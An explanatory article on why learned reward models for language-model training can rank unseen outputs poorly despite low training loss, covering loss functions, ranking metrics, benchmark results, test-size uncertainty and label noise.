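# Why learned reward models rank new outputs poorly despite low training loss

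## What is a reward model, and how is its ranking measured?

A reward model is a machine learning model that gives a piece of text a numerical score, as a substitute for human or expert judgement. Developers of large language models need reward models because people can read only a small fraction of what a language model writes during training. Annotators judge a sample of outputs, and the developers train a reward model on those judgements. They then use its scores to choose which outputs to keep or to train the language model further. The approach became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train ChatGPT.

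A reward model is useful to the extent that it ranks new outputs correctly. It can fit its training data closely and still rank unseen outputs little better than chance. Understanding how this can happen requires knowing both what training minimises and how researchers measure ranking quality, since these are different quantities.

### Prompts, responses and scores

A prompt is the text a language model receives, either a single question or the whole conversation so far. A response is the text it produces in return. The policy is the language model whose responses are being evaluated. The term comes from reinforcement learning. For any prompt x, the policy defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y. Sampling several times for the same prompt usually gives different responses, some better than others.

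*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026) defines a reward model as a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a real number. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by adding a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number, then training the whole model on human judgements (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

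### Two kinds of training data

Those judgements come in two forms. In a preference pair, an annotator sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. With numerical scores, an annotator rates each response separately, often from 1 to 5.

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and preferences on the same responses. Annotators first rated each of two responses for helpfulness and four other attributes, then compared them on a scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. The two kinds of label largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Preferences added some detail, since annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

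Each kind of data has its own loss, meaning the number that training makes as small as possible. For preference pairs it is usually the Bradley–Terry loss. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the underlying model to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, who wanted to estimate playing strengths from the results of contests, and to its later formalisation by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Applied to responses, the model gives the probability that an annotator prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻:

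P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's actual choice:

Bradley–Terry loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is now the response that the annotator marked as better. If the two scores are equal, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the better response scores one point higher it is 0.31, and at five points higher it is below 0.01. If the better response scores one point *lower*, the loss is 1.31. Training averages this over all the pairs and adjusts the reward model's parameters to bring the average down.

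The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score does not change the result. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

When annotators disagree, the "right" order is less obvious. Halpern and colleagues show that if the training data were unlimited and the reward model could give each response any score, the scores with the lowest loss would rank the responses to a prompt by their Borda score. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. A response that most people find acceptable can therefore outrank one that some people love and others dislike. Real reward models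 have limited data and share parameters across all prompts, so they only approximate this order.

For numerical ratings, the usual choice is the squared-error loss:

squared-error loss = ( r(x, y) − s )²

where s is the annotator's rating of response y. A prediction of 3.5 for a response rated 4 contributes 0.25. Here the scores do have a fixed scale, because the reward model has to reproduce the rating itself.

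The two losses are related. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that the expected Bradley–Terry loss is bounded by the squared error, up to a constant factor, because if each predicted score is close to the true score, the difference between two predicted scores is close to the true difference. The choice between the losses made a modest difference in a matched comparison by Wang and colleagues. On a public test set, a reward model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, one trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss scored 91.5%, and a combination scored 94.1%.

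### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, and the result depends only on which response ranks first.

Developers also filter training data with a reward model. In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, the policy writes perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the developers fine-tune it on those that score highest. They can keep the best response to each prompt or the best responses overall. The second option requires comparing scores across prompts, which Bradley–Terry training on pairs from the same prompt does not make comparable. Lambert suggests checking this procedure by training a second copy of the policy on randomly chosen responses. If training on the top-scoring responses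 works no better, either the reward model or the pool of responses is giving no useful signal on those prompts.

The third use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Repeated many times, this can carry the policy a long way from where it began, and developers track the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a current policy π and a starting policy π₀, it is

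KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

with the sum running over all possible responses y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Take a prompt with just two possible responses, each with probability one half at the start. If training moves the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.37.

Most RLHF implementations subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, training maximises the average of r(x, y) minus KL(π ‖ π₀)/β, so a larger β lets the policy move further from π₀. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(β·r(x, y)), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

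That formula also shows how a small scoring error can have a large effect on the trained policy. Suppose one of the two responses in that example is slightly worse, but a scoring error puts it 0.5 points ahead. With β = 1, the trained policy writes the worse response 62% of the time. With β = 10, it does so more than 99% of the time. The KL penalty is partly meant to limit over-optimisation, the stage at which the reward-model score keeps rising but true quality no longer does.

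### Measuring fit and measuring order

The training loss is the reward model's average loss on the data it learned from. The held-out loss is its average loss on the held-out set, which is labelled data that the developers kept out of training. If the held-out loss is much higher than the training loss, the model has learned things about the training examples that do not carry over to new ones.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured that gap for each preference pair. They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and held out in the other five. For the vast majority of pairs, the reward model gave the annotator's choice a higher probability when the pair had been in training. They split the data by user, so that no annotator's judgements appeared in both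 the training and held-out data. How the data is split matters because a held-out set may test only some kinds of unseen data. Halpern and colleagues distinguish new responses, new prompts and new people.

Unlike a ranking, a loss also depends on the size of the scores. Doubling every score keeps the responses in the same order, but it lowers the Bradley–Terry loss on correctly ordered pairs and raises it on incorrectly ordered ones. Researchers therefore report separate measures of ranking.

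The most common measure of a reward model's ranking is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair as correct only if the preferred response scores strictly higher, so a tie is an error. Random scoring gives 50% accuracy.

When the responses have numerical quality ratings, a correlation is also possible. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, set out the three standard ones, all of which run from −1 to 1:

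- Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is the sum of the products of their deviations from their means, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations.
- Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. For n responses without ties it equals 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a response's two ranks.
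- Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders.

Stretching or squeezing the scores without changing their order can change the Pearson correlation, but not Kendall's tau or pairwise accuracy. If there are no ties and every possible pair is counted, pairwise accuracy = (1 + tau) / 2.

Suppose a prompt has five responses, A to E, ordered from best to worst by true quality. The reward model ranks them 3, 1, 5, 4 and 2, respectively.

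| Response | True rank | Reward model's rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 18)/(5 × 24) = 0.1. The reward model orders five of the ten pairs correctly (A above C and D; B above C, D and E), so pairwise accuracy is 50% and Kendall's tau is zero. It ranks E, the worst response, second. Although the ranking contains almost no information, best-of-5 selection would still pick B, the second-best response.

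One such ranking provides very little evidence about a reward model. Xu and colleagues give the variance of the Spearman correlation between two unrelated rankings of n items as 1/(n − 1), so the standard deviation for five responses is 0.5. A correlation of 0.1 is two standard deviations above zero only when there are about 400 independent responses.

Pooling responses from many prompts can make the correlation misleading, because some prompts are easy and draw good responses from almost any policy, while others are hard. A reward model that only recognised easy prompts could show a fairly high correlation across the pool and still be useless for choosing among responses to the same prompt. The within-prompt correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the quality ratings before correlating them. It is the relevant measure for best-of-n selection.

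### Converting a correlation into an accuracy

Some studies report correlations and others report accuracy. To compare them, we can convert exactly between the two measures if scores and true quality together follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve.

Draw two responses at random. The pair is in the right order if the difference in score and the difference in quality have the same sign. Both differences are normal with mean zero, and their correlation is the same Pearson correlation r that holds between score and quality. A classical result known as Sheppard's theorem, which Xu and colleagues restate, gives the probability that both differences are positive as 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). By symmetry the probability that both are negative is the same. Adding the two gives

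pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This is equivalent to Greiner's relation of 1909, tau = (2/π)·arcsin(r), which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) uses to pass from Pearson to Kendall. The Spearman correlation in a large sample is (6/π)·arcsin(r/2), which is always within about 0.02 of r. Together the formulas give these values:

| Spearman | Pearson | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy |
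|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 53% |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 57% |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 90% |

A Spearman correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 thus means that the reward model orders 53 to 57 pairs in every hundred correctly. An accuracy of 70%, which may sound mediocre, corresponds to a much stronger correlation of about 0.57. (The five-response example had a correlation of 0.1 and an accuracy of exactly 50%. Small samples scatter around the formula.)

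The conversion assumes that the pairs are drawn at random from the same pool of responses used to compute the correlation, and test sets seldom meet that condition. Wang and colleagues removed pairs on which their annotators disagreed widely or had no clear average preference, so the remaining pairs are easier to judge. Ma and colleagues had a language model write one response to satisfy a particular user's wishes and another to violate them. When human raters scored how well the responses met those wishes, the first kind averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5, a far wider gap than there would usually be between two ordinary samples from one policy.

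A reward model's measured accuracy depends on which pairs it is tested on. Wang and colleagues' reward model trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss had an accuracy of 97.5% on chat pairs that set a good response against a bad one, but 80.3% on pairs that set a great response against a merely good one. The formula would convert those accuracies to Spearman correlations of about 1.0 and 0.8 for the same model. Neither figure measures how well the model ranks a new batch of responses from the policy in use.

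## How well do reward models rank outputs they have not seen?

Published results range from nearly random ordering to more than 80% of pairs ordered correctly, and the same reward model can score near either end depending on the test. In the studies below, most rank correlations with human ratings fall between about 0.4 and 0.75, but some are between 0.1 and 0.2, particularly in fields where human judges barely agree with each other.

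### The same reward models on two tests

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained 120 reward models and compared 17 of them on several public test sets. One was RewardBench, a widely used set from 2024 in which the worse response is usually recognisably flawed, for example factually wrong or unsafe. Another was Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The human-preference part uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The correctness part compares right answers with wrong ones on five established tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

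| Reward models | RewardBench | PPE human preferences | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on the Tulu 3 language model, with Tulu preference data in training | 76.2–85.9% | 59.5–63.5% | 57.5–61.6% |
| Five with a different base model, or trained only on the Skywork preference data | 87.1–89.3% | 61.0–63.5% | 59.3–64.6% |

On average, the nine Tulu models ordered about 80% of pairs correctly on RewardBench and 62% on human preferences. Five others scored almost nine points higher on RewardBench but less than half a point higher on human preferences. Three more were trained on deliberately reversed preferences and mostly did badly everywhere. If the human-preference pairs were random draws from one pool of responses, accuracies of 60 to 64% would correspond to Spearman correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

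Disagreement among labelers about which of two chatbot answers is better probably explains some of the shortfall. It can't explain all of it, because the same reward models did no better on the correctness pairs, where one answer is objectively wrong.

RewardBench, the older test, is also a poor guide to which reward model is better. One model trained only on Skywork data scored 9.5 points higher than a Tulu-trained one on RewardBench (88.3% against 78.8%) but 2.4 points lower on human preferences (61.1% against 63.5%). Without the three models with reversed training data, the correlation between the two sets of scores in the published figures is only about 0.26. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 across all 17 models, including those three.

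### Familiar and unfamiliar outputs

Reward models do better when the held-out set comes from the same source as the training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) trained small reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset with four responses to each prompt, each rated for helpfulness. On 1,123 prompts kept out of training, when two responses to the same prompt had different ratings, the models still ordered them correctly only 73 to 76% of the time.

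A reward model for creative writing started at a similar accuracy but dropped much further. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in reply to a prompt, and treated the story with more upvotes as the better one. It trained a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on 43,827 pairs from before 2023 and tested it on 2,480 later pairs. The reward model ordered 78% of the later pairs correctly, compared with 73% for the best language model prompted to choose between the stories. The test was easier because it excluded pairs with similar upvote counts.

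Two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model scored them. Forty-six online readers then compared the highest-scoring story for each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. They chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41%.

This result is weaker than it may look, because the two stories were the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64. If scores are normally distributed, those two are about 4.7 standard deviations apart, so even a mediocre scorer should usually produce a clear winner. Under the same bivariate normal assumption as before, a 57–41 split implies a correlation of only about 0.06 between the reward model's scores and an individual reader's opinion. The correlation with the average reader's opinion would be higher, because individual opinions vary a lot. Still, a reward model with 78% held-out accuracy on Reddit stories could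 barely predict which AI-written story a given reader would like.

In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), researchers at ByteDance Seed and M-A-P tested existing reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. They removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs with large differences in length, and kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators agreed on the better text. Four reward models of the standard kind, which output a single number, picked the text the annotators preferred 52.7% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Two of the four were Skywork models that picked the best of four responses 73 to 76% of the time on RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%.

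The four models' scores varied. RM-Mistral-7B reached 62.6% on the English pairs, which is far above chance for a test of that size. AceMath-7B is a reward model for mathematics, so its failure on fiction is unsurprising. The published results also probably contain an error, because the English figures for AceMath and the larger Skywork model are identical in seven of eight genres. Leaving out both sets of figures raises the average to 54.7%, which doesn't change the conclusion much.

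Three other reward models in the study were generative, meaning they write out their reasoning before choosing. The best reached 81.8% accuracy in English and 73.3% in Chinese, so the annotators' preferences were fairly predictable. But written reasoning alone was not enough, since another generative model scored only 56.8% and 50.3%. In LitBench, adding written reasoning reduced a generative model's accuracy to 72%.

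### Correlations with ratings

Reward models for robots watch images or video of a robot and score its progress on a task. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 180,000 examples labelled by a larger AI model, then compared its judgements with human ratings on 1,000 randomly chosen test items. The Spearman correlation was 0.42 when the model scored items one at a time and 0.55 when it compared two directly. An earlier reward model, RoboReward, reached 0.38 and 0.49.

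In the same study, the new reward model had a respectable absolute error but ranked outputs only modestly well. It scored 74.5 out of 100 on a measure of absolute error across the full test set, which means it missed by about one point on average on a five-point scale. A model that always answered "3" would score 70 if the true ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, yet it could not rank outputs at all.

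*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained on camera images from simulated robot tasks. The true scores came from the simulator's reward function, so human disagreement did not affect the results. On new recordings of the training tasks, the model ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when the true rewards differed by between 6% and 70% of the full range.

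Kendall's tau within each recording was high when an expert policy controlled the robot and much lower when the robot moved at random. A robot moving at random makes little progress, so most of its true rewards are close together and the reward model has to detect tiny differences. This is a problem for reinforcement learning from scratch, because an untrained policy at first behaves more or less at random.

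The reward model had been trained on opening drawers but not on closing them. Krack and colleagues found that its pairwise accuracy was 93% for opening and 51% for closing, while tau was 0.82 for opening and 0.47 for closing. Tau for closing was well above zero because it used only pairs from the same recording, while accuracy included pairs from different recordings. On the same pairs, 51% accuracy would normally imply a tau close to zero. Krack and colleagues attribute the lower scores on closing to the simulator's reward for that task, which is mostly all-or-nothing and stays near zero when the robot moves at random. On expert recordings alone, tau fell less, from 0.94 for opening to 0.72 for closing.

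In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked several language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. Their answers had Pearson correlations of 0.42 to 0.50 with human judgements, compared with 0.59 for a model trained specifically on this kind of data. The language models agreed with the human label 70 to 74% of the time, about as often as human raters agreed with each other (73%).

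Some papers report higher correlations. In *CogEvol* (2026), a reward built from prompted language models reached a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with human ratings of 128 generated learning pages. Half of the pages came from a small model and half from a large one, and it is easier to tell weak work from strong work than to rank several outputs from one policy. *ReviewGuard* (2026) trained a model to predict the long-term impact of scientific papers. With a reward derived from citations, the model reached a correlation of 0.78 on 1,000 held-out papers. With other versions of the reward, the correlation was as low as 0.54.

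### Where correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 appear

The best-documented cases come from scientific peer review, where the lowest agreement is often between human reviewers. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, analysed 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, a large machine learning conference, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.18 between pairs of human reviewers at ICLR 2026.

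Language models prompted to review papers produce scattered results:

- *Paper Circle* (2026) tested four language models on 50 ICLR papers. Their correlations with human scores were generally below 0.25, even though their absolute errors on several of the scores were moderate.
- In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), also with 50 papers, one model's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the average human score and another's had −0.02.
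- *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports −0.006 for one automated reviewing system on ICLR 2025 papers.
- Guo found 0.44 for Claude Opus 5.5 on 99 papers, where a single human reviewer managed 0.23. Two OpenAI models reached 0.31 and 0.32 on 119 papers, against 0.14 for a human.

A low correlation with labels like these does not necessarily mean the scorer is bad. If reviewers' errors are independent and two reviewers correlate at 0.18, even a perfect judge of the quality they are trying to assess would correlate at only about 0.42 (the square root of 0.18) with one reviewer's score. A scorer at 0.15 would be far below that, but it would predict a reviewer's score almost as well as another reviewer does.

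These reviewing systems are also prompted language models that nobody trained on review scores, so they have no training loss to compare with the held-out figure. None of the studies above reports a trained reward model with both a very low training loss and a within-prompt Spearman correlation of 0.1 to 0.2, so it is unclear how common that combination is. It is possible in principle, because *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, a reward model can order every training pair correctly and still fail to generalise to words it has not seen. The results on creative writing suggest that near-chance ranking also happens in practice, at least when the new outputs differ from the training data.

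### How much a small test can show

Many of these figures come from tests with 50 to 120 items, which is too few to measure a weak correlation. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation. It converts a correlation r into z = ½·log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent items. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval. The method is exact enough for Pearson correlations and slightly optimistic for Spearman. For a measured correlation of 0.15, it gives:

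| Independent items | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | −0.13 to 0.41 |
| 100 | −0.05 to 0.34 |
| 350 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 to 0.21 |

If a reward model's measured correlation is 0.15 on 100 items, the model might be useless, or it might be nearly as good as some of the robot reward models above. If the true correlation is 0.15, a test needs about 350 items to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 780 items for a true correlation of 0.1 and about 190 for 0.2. Estimating the correlation to within 0.05 takes around 1,500 items.

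The same calculation gives an interval of −0.03 to 0.49 for a correlation of 0.25 measured in the 50-paper studies. The intervals for 0.60 and −0.02 do not overlap, so sampling error probably does not explain the difference between them. Guo's comparison between language models and human reviewers is less certain, because the advantage of 0.21 for Claude Opus 5.5 has an interval of −0.01 to 0.42, which includes zero. Even with 1,000 items, the 0.42 in *TrustRoboReward* has an interval of about 0.37 to 0.47, which includes the older reward model's 0.38.

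Pairwise accuracy is also unreliable when the test is small. A test needs roughly 2,200 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 53% accuracy (a Spearman correlation of about 0.1) from random guessing. Results for individual categories are often much less reliable than the overall figure because they use fewer pairs. In *Beyond Correctness*, the accuracies for English poetry range from 36% to 92% and are all multiples of 4%, which suggests a test of about 25 pairs. With that few pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

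All of these numbers assume that test items are independent, and often they are not. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.12 with human scores across 238 pairs of reviews (p = 0.07). But those pairs came from only 60 papers, and several reviews of one paper provide less information than the same number of reviews of different papers. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the p-value suggests. Responses to the same prompt have the same problem, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculate most of their intervals by resampling whole prompts instead of individual responses.

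## Why does a low training loss not guarantee a good ranking?

A Bradley–Terry loss close to zero guarantees only that the reward model orders nearly all of its training pairs the way the annotators did. Any pair in the wrong order has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so an average loss of 0.01 means that at most 1.4% of the pairs are in the wrong order. With an average loss of 0.4, more than half of them could be.

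### The loss can fall while the order stays the same

The margin of a preference pair is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score. A positive margin means the pair is in the right order.

| Margins | Mean Bradley–Terry loss | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1, one at −1 | 0.41 | 9 |
| Nine at 5, one at −1 | 0.14 | 9 |
| Eight at 5, two at −0.1 | 0.15 | 8 |

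The second row's loss is two thirds lower than the first's, but every pair is ranked the same way. The third row's loss is also much lower than the first's, although that row has one more error. Multiplying every score in the first row by five would raise the mean loss to 0.51, because it would also widen the margin on the wrong pair. But a neural network can widen some margins without changing others. If training can't easily correct the wrong pair, it can still reduce the loss by widening the margins on the other nine.

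Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove a more general result about responses that are almost identical. A neural network gives such responses almost the same score, whatever its parameters, so the loss on the pair is about 0.69 whether the order is right or wrong. A reward model can therefore order the pair incorrectly even when its loss is arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable loss. This does not contradict the guarantee above, because the lowest achievable loss in this case is far above zero.

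Squared error has a different weakness. Suppose an easy prompt has two responses rated 5 and 4, and a hard prompt has two rated 2 and 1.

| Response | Rating | Model predicting each prompt's average | Model that knows only which response is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, better | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Easy prompt, worse | 4 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Hard prompt, better | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Hard prompt, worse | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
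| Mean squared error | | 0.25 | 2.25 |

Suppose two responses to one prompt have true scores of 1 and 2, and two responses to another prompt have true scores of 4 and 5. A model that always predicts 3 has a mean squared error of 2.5. A model that predicts each prompt's average score cuts that error by 90%, to 0.25, but gives both responses to a prompt the same score, so it can't rank them. A model that predicts 2.5 for the worse response to each prompt and 3.5 for the better one ranks both pairs correctly, but its error is 2.25, nine times that of the model that predicts the averages.

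Machine translation researchers deliberately build scorers like the first model to estimate how hard a text is to translate. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025) describes one that reads only the source text. If two translations of a text have human scores of 76 and 98, its training target is their average, 87. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses similar scorers as a control when comparing ways to evaluate translation metrics. These scorers give every translation of a text the same score, so a sound evaluation method should rank them low.

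Reducing squared error eventually improves the ranking, since the bound in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* also limits the rate of wrongly ordered pairs. But the errors must first become small compared with the differences between responses to the same prompt. In the example, two errors of 0.5 in opposite directions are just enough to erase a difference of 1. Bradley–Terry training on pairs from one prompt avoids this particular problem because the prompt's average cancels out.

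### Networks can fit wrong labels

Annotators often disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If there were no ties and errors were independent between sessions, 68% agreement would mean that about one judgement in five was wrong. The sample is small, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found in two larger datasets that the typical annotator was routinely inconsistent.

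A flexible model can fit labelling errors as well as correct labels. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give a minimal example in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, there is a 27% chance that the annotator prefers the third option in that single comparison. If that happens, the loss keeps falling as the third option's score rises towards infinity, so the ranking with the lowest loss puts the third option first even though its true reward is 0.

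In real reward-model data, almost every pair has only one label, so most of the data resembles that single comparison. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that training on the data more than once quickly caused overfitting, with an obvious rise in held-out loss. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second pass and attributes it to memorisation. Both teams therefore trained on each example only once.

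A reward model can also reach a low loss without memorising errors. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that when a model was trained on only the pairs with the strongest preferences, its loss fell rapidly to zero while it learned surface patterns. The 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made test performance worse.

Random label errors shrink the reward margin between two responses but don't reverse their order, provided fewer than 50% of the labels are swapped and there is enough data to estimate how often each response wins. Suppose annotators would prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and 30% of all labels are then swapped at random. A now wins 66% of the time, and the margin that best fits the data drops from 2.2 to 0.7, but A still ranks higher.

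In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped between 0 and 50% of the preference labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained reward models of two sizes. With 10% of labels swapped, pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped and reached chance only at 50%. The average margin between the two responses' scores shrank much sooner, halving at about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

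The harm from wrong labels depends heavily on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, both models kept most of their signal. Swapping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. This test is extreme because it makes every one of those labels wrong, while annotators who can't decide between two responses would get about half of them right. But if labels consistently favour the worse response on a certain kind of pair, the reward model learns the wrong order for that kind of pair, and its training loss can be low because it has learned those errors well.

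Some near-chance results may come from poor labels. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored below 55% on hard chat pairs after training on either HH-RLHF or another popular dataset. In another experiment, 70-billion-parameter models scored 60% or less with each of three older datasets but above 80% with HelpSteer2, which has more consistent labels. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so label quality may not explain the whole difference.

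### Noisy test labels lower the measured correlation

Errors in the labels of a held-out set make a reward model look worse than it is. The size of the effect depends on label reliability, the share of the variation in labels that reflects real differences in quality. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, treats each rating as a true score plus a random error and shows that even a perfect predictor of the true score can only reach a correlation equal to the square root of the reliability. For an imperfect reward model the same reasoning gives

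measured correlation ≈ true correlation × √(label reliability)

If the labels have a reliability of 0.25, only a quarter of their variance comes from differences in true quality, and the rest is random noise. The noise makes the labels' standard deviation twice that of true quality but doesn't change their covariance with the reward model's scores, so the measured correlation is half the true one. A true correlation of 0.30 would be measured as 0.15.

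Averaging ratings from several raters reduces the error. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), by the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Raters per response | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation | A true 0.30 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

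*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies this correction to an automatic scorer that estimates how safe a street looks in a photograph. The scorer's correlation with the average human rating was 0.262. The highest possible correlation was 0.737, so the corrected correlation is 0.262/0.737 = 0.355. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, so the scorer's correlation with single ratings would have been about 0.13.

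The limit on what a model can achieve is higher than the agreement between two human raters, though that agreement is often quoted as the limit. As in the peer-review example, the correlation between two raters only gives the reliability of one rating. In the noisiest of Uto's simulations, two raters had an agreement score of 0.48, while a perfect predictor scored 0.80 against their average.

Pairwise accuracy has a similar limit. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs, five designers vote on each pair, and on average 74% of them side with the majority. That is only five points above the 69% expected from random votes, which is higher than 50% because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. *TASTE* treats any model accuracy above 78% on this data as suspect.

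Dropping contested pairs also makes the labels more reliable. Dropping these pairs and ignoring outlying votes raised agreement between Wang and colleagues' raters from 0.49 to 0.88 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but also made the test easier.

Ratings are also less reliable within prompts than across a whole dataset. For example, ratings might have a variance of 1.0 from differences between prompts, 0.25 from differences between responses to the same prompt, and 0.75 from rater error. Real differences would then account for 62.5% of the total variance, but only 25% of the variance left after subtracting each prompt's average. A dataset with good overall agreement can therefore still be too noisy to measure within-prompt ranking well.

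A measured correlation of 0.15 could come from a weak reward model, noisy labels, or both. Noise alone can rarely explain a correlation that low. For a reward model with a true correlation of 0.8 to measure 0.15, the labels' reliability would have to be about 0.035, far below even that of the street-safety ratings. The formula also assumes that the reward model's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. If both score long answers too highly, this shared error raises the measured correlation, and the correction inflates it further.

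### Some preferences do not fit a single score

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number per response explains every comparison. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this means assuming that preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), that only the difference between the two scores matters, and that it makes no difference who is judging.

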